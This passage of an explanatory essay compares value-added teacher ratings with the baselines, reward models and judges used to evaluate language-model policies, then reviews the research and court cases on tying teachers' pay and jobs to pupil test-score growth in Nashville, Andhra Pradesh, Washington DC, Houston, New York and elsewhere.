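A developer who can tell easy requests from hard ones can correct for differences in difficulty, as a value-added model corrects for students' earlier scores. If the difficulty depends on something missing from the log, the comparison between models can be biased, just as a teacher's rating can be biased by unrecorded differences between students. Assigning users to models at random solves this problem, and is much easier than assigning children to teachers at random.

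Conversations with several turns are harder to compare, because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Suppose a request is ambiguous. The reference policy guesses what the user means and succeeds 50% of the time, while the new policy asks a question first and succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer gives the reference policy the conversation after the user has answered that question, it may also succeed 90% of the time. The measured gain would then be zero, even though asking the question raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. For a fair baseline, the reference policy has to start from the first message, with a user who can respond to what it writes. That user is often simulated and may not react as a person would.

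*Predicted baselines* use regression, as schools do. To save computing time, a developer might train a model to predict the reference policy's success rate from the text of the prompt. Suppose it predicts 50% for both proofs and arithmetic, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. A policy identical to the reference would then have an average gain of −0.3 on proofs and +0.3 on arithmetic. This error is harmless in ordinary policy-gradient training, and when two policies answer the same prompts. But if one policy answers mostly proof prompts and the other mostly arithmetic, the comparison unfairly favours the second. The developer can check the predictions by running the reference policy on a random sample of prompts, which is the experiment that schools find difficult to run.

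### The judge and the opponent

Even with an observed baseline, a developer can be certain that training raised the score without knowing whether users are better off, because the score comes from a reward model or a judge. As with school tests, changing the measure can change the result. For example, the two public reward models used to evaluate Shen and colleagues' contrastive policy gave widely different figures for how often it did better.

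Many evaluations report a win rate against a comparison model. The choice of that model also affects the result, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about law. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a steady model scores 1 on both subjects, while an uneven one scores 4 on cooking and −1 on law.

| Comparison model's score on every prompt | Steady model's win rate | Uneven model's win rate |
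|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 63% |
| 3 | 12% | 37% |

The steady model does better than the uneven one against the weak opponent, but worse against the strong one. Against a weak opponent, the uneven model's brilliant cooking answers earn little more than good ones would, while its poor legal answers earn much less. Against a strong opponent, only brilliant answers have much chance of winning. Comparing average gains in score would avoid this problem, because the baseline cancels out when one model's gain is subtracted from the other's.

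Real judges are less consistent than this. In 2025 Yi Xu and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of one baseline system. The judges' preferences were sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the ranking of systems depended on which one served as the baseline. Comparing every system with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

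Teachers' ratings depend on the comparison group too. A 2016 study covered in Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues' review found that some teachers changed performance category when the researchers compared them with teachers in several districts instead of only their own.

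## What happened when pay and jobs depended on value-added

An accurate rating helps pupils only if somebody acts on it. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have studied several places that tied teachers' pay or jobs to their pupils' progress. Only two of the schemes below relied on test scores alone. The others also used classroom observation, in which a principal or trained observer scores lessons, so their results do not show the effect of value-added by itself.

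| Scheme | Weight of pupils' score growth | Weight of observation | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, 2006–09 | 100% | None | Bonuses of up to $15,000 a year |
| Andhra Pradesh, India, 2005–07 | 100% | None | Bonuses averaging about 3% of a year's pay |
| Washington DC, early years: teachers with value-added scores | 55% | 35% | Dismissal, bonuses, permanent raises |
| Washington DC, early years: most other teachers | 5% | 75% | The same |
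| Hillsborough County, Florida (Gates-funded) | 40% | 60% | Pay and staffing decisions |
| Tennessee's state system | 35% | 50% | Tenure and staffing decisions |

### Bonuses in Nashville

In *Teacher Pay for Performance*, Springer, Ballou and colleagues (2010) tested value-added bonuses on 296 volunteer middle-school mathematics teachers, about half of whom they randomly made eligible. To rate a teacher, they took each pupil's gain over the year, subtracted the average gain of all Tennessee pupils with the same starting score, and averaged the results across the class.

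A teacher earned $5,000 for reaching a level that only the top fifth of Nashville's teachers had reached before the experiment, and $15,000 for reaching the level of the top 5%. Teachers did not compete with each other, so in principle all of them could earn a bonus.

Over three years, eligible teachers' pupils scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than other teachers' pupils, which was not statistically significant. Fifth grade was an exception, with gains of 0.18 in the second year and 0.20 in the third. But the fifth graders from the second year had lost their advantage by the end of sixth grade. Fifth-grade teachers more often taught the same pupils several subjects, which may explain part of the difference between grades.

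Without a control group, Nashville could easily have credited the bonuses with improving results, because the share of teachers who won them rose each year. Based on past results, about 20% of teachers would have qualified for a bonus. In the experiment, 29% of the eligible teachers won one in the first year, 38% in the second and 52% in the third. But scores were rising across the city, including in the control group, perhaps because schools were getting used to a new test. Weaker teachers were also more likely to leave the experiment, and only half of the volunteers stayed to the end.

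Springer and colleagues checked whether the targets had been too high. About half of the teachers who were not eligible for bonuses could have qualified for the smallest bonus if their pupils had answered two or three more of about 55 questions correctly. They also applied Jacob and Levitt's test for cheating and found that suspicious classes were no more common among eligible teachers than among the others.

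The simplest explanation is that the bonuses hardly changed how teachers worked. In surveys, eligible teachers reported about the same effort and methods as the control group. Most teachers liked the idea of paying better teachers more, but few agreed that the bonus winners were better teachers, or that missing a bonus meant they needed to improve. Vanderbilt University's *Team incentives alone do not boost student performance* (2013) reports that a later two-year experiment with team bonuses also found no effect.

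### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Bonuses worked much better in rural India. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 100 government primary schools to bonuses for individual teachers, 100 to equal bonuses for everyone in the school, and 100 to a control group. In the first year the formula was

bonus = 500 rupees × (average gain in percentage points − 5)

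with no bonus for smaller gains. If a class's average rose from 30% to 42%, its teacher earned 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The five-point deduction allowed for what pupils had forgotten over the summer before the first test, and the researchers dropped it in the second year. This formula is cruder than a value-added model because it makes no comparison with similar pupils elsewhere.

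After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 on average and group bonuses by 0.15. Scores also rose by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards bonuses, so coaching for the tests that did count cannot easily explain all the gains. Outside teams ran and marked the tests, and pupils who missed the final test counted against the bonus.

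On unannounced visits, observers found teachers absent about a quarter of the time in both bonus and control schools. When present, teachers in bonus schools were no more likely to be teaching than those in control schools. But in interviews, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had specially prepared pupils for the tests, compared with 32% in control schools. They were also more likely to give practice tests (30% against 14%) and extra classes outside school hours (16% against 5%).

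The year-end scores became the next year's baseline, which could have produced a ratchet effect. But the overall gain grew from 0.15 standard deviations after one year to 0.22 after two. Teachers had no guarantee that the programme would continue, so they may have worried less about later targets.

In a parallel trial, other schools received an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Individual bonuses cost about the same per school as this extra support and raised scores three times as much.

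*Teachers’ Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* reports that pupils whose high-school teachers took part in a performance-pay experiment had completed an extra quarter of a year of university education by their late twenties. They earned less at first, while more of them were studying, but earned more later.

### Washington's threat of dismissal

Washington DC's public schools began rating teachers under a system called IMPACT in 2009. Teachers rated "Highly Effective" could earn bonuses and permanent raises, while a teacher rated "Minimally Effective" two years in a row lost their job. Individual value-added counted for half of the rating at first, but only for mathematics and reading teachers in tested grades, who made up less than a fifth of the workforce.

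The economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below the "Effective" line with those just above it. The two groups had nearly the same scores, but only the lower group faced dismissal the following year. According to NBER's *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, the threat increased voluntary departures among low-rated teachers by 11 percentage points and improved the performance of those who stayed by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' ratings.

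That improvement was in the IMPACT rating itself, which for most teachers depended mainly on observation, so it could have happened without any rise in pupils' scores. What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, declined to endorse the 2013 version of the study because the paper lacked enough information to show that the teachers on either side of the line were alike to begin with.

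In a later study (2017), Adnot, Dee, Katz and Wyckoff examined pupils' scores. When low-rated teachers left, achievement rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. When other teachers left, scores tended to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant. The gains were large, but they depended on Washington finding better replacements, which a district with few applicants might not manage.

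### The Gates-funded partnerships

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for a broader reform in three school districts and four groups of charter schools. The sites rated teachers on pupils' progress and observed lessons, then used the ratings in decisions about training, pay and jobs. The weight given to each measure varied between sites, so Hillsborough County's weights are one example.

In the interim report *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) noted that five of their six estimates of the effect on achievement had recently been rising, after little or negative impact in the early years.

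The final report, by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) of the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research, found no improvement in graduation rates or other pupil outcomes, according to THE Journal's *Gates 'Effective Teaching' Initiative Delivers Few Benefits in Face of Failures* (2018). Newly hired teachers were no more effective than before, and poor and minority pupils had no better access to good teachers. Teachers did find the training useful.

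The final report suggests that the sites may have "succeeded more at measuring teaching effectiveness than at using the information". It also mentions teachers' resistance to using ratings in tenure and dismissal decisions. The evaluation covered the whole package, so it cannot show what effect value-added had on its own.

### Reforms across the states

Bellwether (2016), an education consultancy, counted 28 states that passed laws between 2009 and 2015 requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures of pupils' achievement. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) studied the national effects of such reforms. Because states adopted the reforms in different years, the researchers could compare changes in states that had already adopted them with changes in states that had not.

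Bleiberg and colleagues found that, on average, the reforms had no detectable effect on test scores, high-school graduation or college enrolment. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out increases as small as 0.015 standard deviations in test scores, or one percentage point in graduation or enrolment. The results did not change when they controlled for other school reforms of the time.

An average of zero can hide differences between states. In the study's 2021 version, pupils' results improved in about six states and fell in about six others. Some of that spread could come from chance or from other policies in those states. For example, Vanderbilt University (2023) describes remarkable changes in achievement in Tennessee after the state reformed teacher evaluation, but Tennessee also adopted tougher standards, changed its tenure rules and put more money into schools at about the same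 time.

### A formula that Houston's teachers could not check

Houston began using value-added scores as a direct reason to dismiss teachers. Pupils' performance made up 50% of a teacher's rating from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left each year, so the district kept far more of them than it intended.

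The scores came from EVAAS, a model owned by the software company SAS, which also supplies Tennessee's system. The district divided each score by its standard error and called a teacher's result "well below" expectations if the ratio was under −2. This ratio measures how confident one can be that a teacher is below average, not how far below. In the invented district from the section on noise, a measured shortfall of 4 points gives a ratio of −1.6 for a teacher with 24 pupils and −2.8 for one with 72, so only the teacher with 72 pupils would get a "well below" result. A shrunken rating, by contrast, still estimates how effective the teacher is.

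The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district, and the district did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having more access than any teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying to rerun the whole district's analysis, which could also have changed other teachers' scores.

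In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the judge let one claim go forward. Teachers with a legal right to their jobs had no meaningful way to check for mistakes in the scores that put those jobs at risk, which could violate their constitutional right to fair procedure. He rejected the other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too flawed to be a rational way to evaluate teachers. The legal standard for rationality is lenient and lets a government use an imprecise method, and Rothstein, an expert for the teachers, had agreed there was good evidence that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

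The case never went to trial. Houston had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016, and in the 2017 settlement it agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures and pay $237,000 toward the teachers' legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. The ruling concerned secrecy and the right to challenge a score, and did not decide whether the scores were accurate. Courts in Florida and Tennessee had rejected similar challenges to value-added itself.

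### A rating that fell from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. Her pupils' growth made up 20 of the 100 points in her overall rating. The state gave her 14 of those 20 points in 2012–13 and 1 the next year, which dropped her from "Effective" to "Ineffective" on that measure. The year after that, she was "Effective" again.

Her pupils passed the state tests at about twice the average rate in both years. The state replied that high scores are not the same as progress, and that 26 of 32 results in her class had been worse than those of similar pupils. But a few wrong answers can greatly lower a growth score when a pupil is near the top of the test. The model predicted a mathematics score of 399 for one of her pupils, who missed two of 66 questions and scored 377. The teacher's growth score for that pupil was 27 out of 100.

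In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Judge Roger McDonough set Lederman's rating aside as arbitrary. He cited the unexplained swing in her scores, her small class and evidence of bias against teachers whose pupils had very high or very low scores. He also objected that the state put 7% of teachers in the lowest category every year, however much pupils had improved.

The evidence of bias was more mixed than the ruling suggests. When the state's expert examined 100 teachers with similar pupils, only three were rated "Ineffective" and 80 were rated "Effective". If those figures are right, the model did not generally penalise teachers of strong pupils. McDonough found that the comparison lacked detail. In any case, the comparison would not explain Lederman's swing, which could have come largely from noise.

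McDonough annulled only this rating. He did not rule on the growth model, because New York had already changed its regulations and suspended the use of these scores for employment decisions through 2018–19.

### The retreat after 2015

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 ended federal pressure on states to use test scores in teacher evaluation. The National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy and research group, counted 43 states that required measures of pupil growth in 2015, 34 in 2019 and 30 in 2022. These measures need not be value-added models, since some states accept targets that a teacher and principal agree on at the start of the year.

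The 2022 count covers state rules, so it does not show how many districts use growth scores in 2026 or what they do with them. In 2024, New York dropped its requirement to use pupils' results in teacher ratings, while Texas has since 2019 given districts extra money for teachers who do well on both observation and pupil growth, which ties the scores to extra pay rather than dismissal. Texas lets districts choose how to measure growth.

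### Why did the results differ?

The size of the bonuses does not explain why they worked in Andhra Pradesh but not in Nashville. The Nashville bonuses were large by local standards, while the average bonus in Andhra Pradesh was about 3% of a year's pay. In the Chinese experiment described earlier, doubling the bonus made no significant difference.

A poor measure does not fully explain the results, since the cruder formula had the better result. Noise also does less harm when bonuses rise steadily with the gain than when scores are used to decide whom to dismiss. Teachers' trust may also matter. Nashville chose a simple formula so that teachers could understand it, but most still did not accept it as a measure of good teaching.

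In Nashville, the researchers paid the bonuses on schedule and no teacher complained of missing one they had earned, so poor implementation cannot explain the result there. It may partly explain the results of the state reforms, which Education Week (2021) reported fell short of recognised good practice in both design and implementation. However, Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that states with more rigorous designs did better. They suggest other reasons, including political opposition, the independence of local districts and the failure to raise pay to make up for less secure jobs.

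An evaluation system that is rigorous on paper may still lead to few dismissals. In 2017 Kraft and Gilmour reported that fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating in most of the 24 states they studied. The table shows how much a state's average score would rise in the first year if it replaced its lowest-rated teachers with average ones, assuming, as in the previous section, that a teacher one standard deviation above average raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations.

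| Share of teachers replaced | Perfect ratings | Ratings with a reliability of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.013 |

Even with perfect ratings, replacing 1% of teachers would have too small an effect for Bleiberg and colleagues to detect. Their result is strong evidence that the reforms did not make teachers in general much more effective, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if states replaced many more of the weakest ones. Washington's experience suggests that replacing more of them can raise scores where good replacements are available.

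The last possibility is that Nashville's teachers could not easily do much more. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that bonuses are more likely to help where teachers normally put in little effort, and where preparing for exams is close to ordinary good teaching. Both conditions seem to hold in Andhra Pradesh. But Andhra Pradesh also differed from Nashville in pay, tests, pupils' starting levels and the bonus formula, so comparing the two cannot confirm this explanation.

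Teachers may also have been willing to improve but not known how, because a value-added score does not show them what to change in their lessons. Washington's teachers also got feedback from observers. Those just above and just below the "Effective" line got the same kind, so the threat of dismissal seems to have caused the difference between them. It is not known whether the threat would have worked without the feedback.
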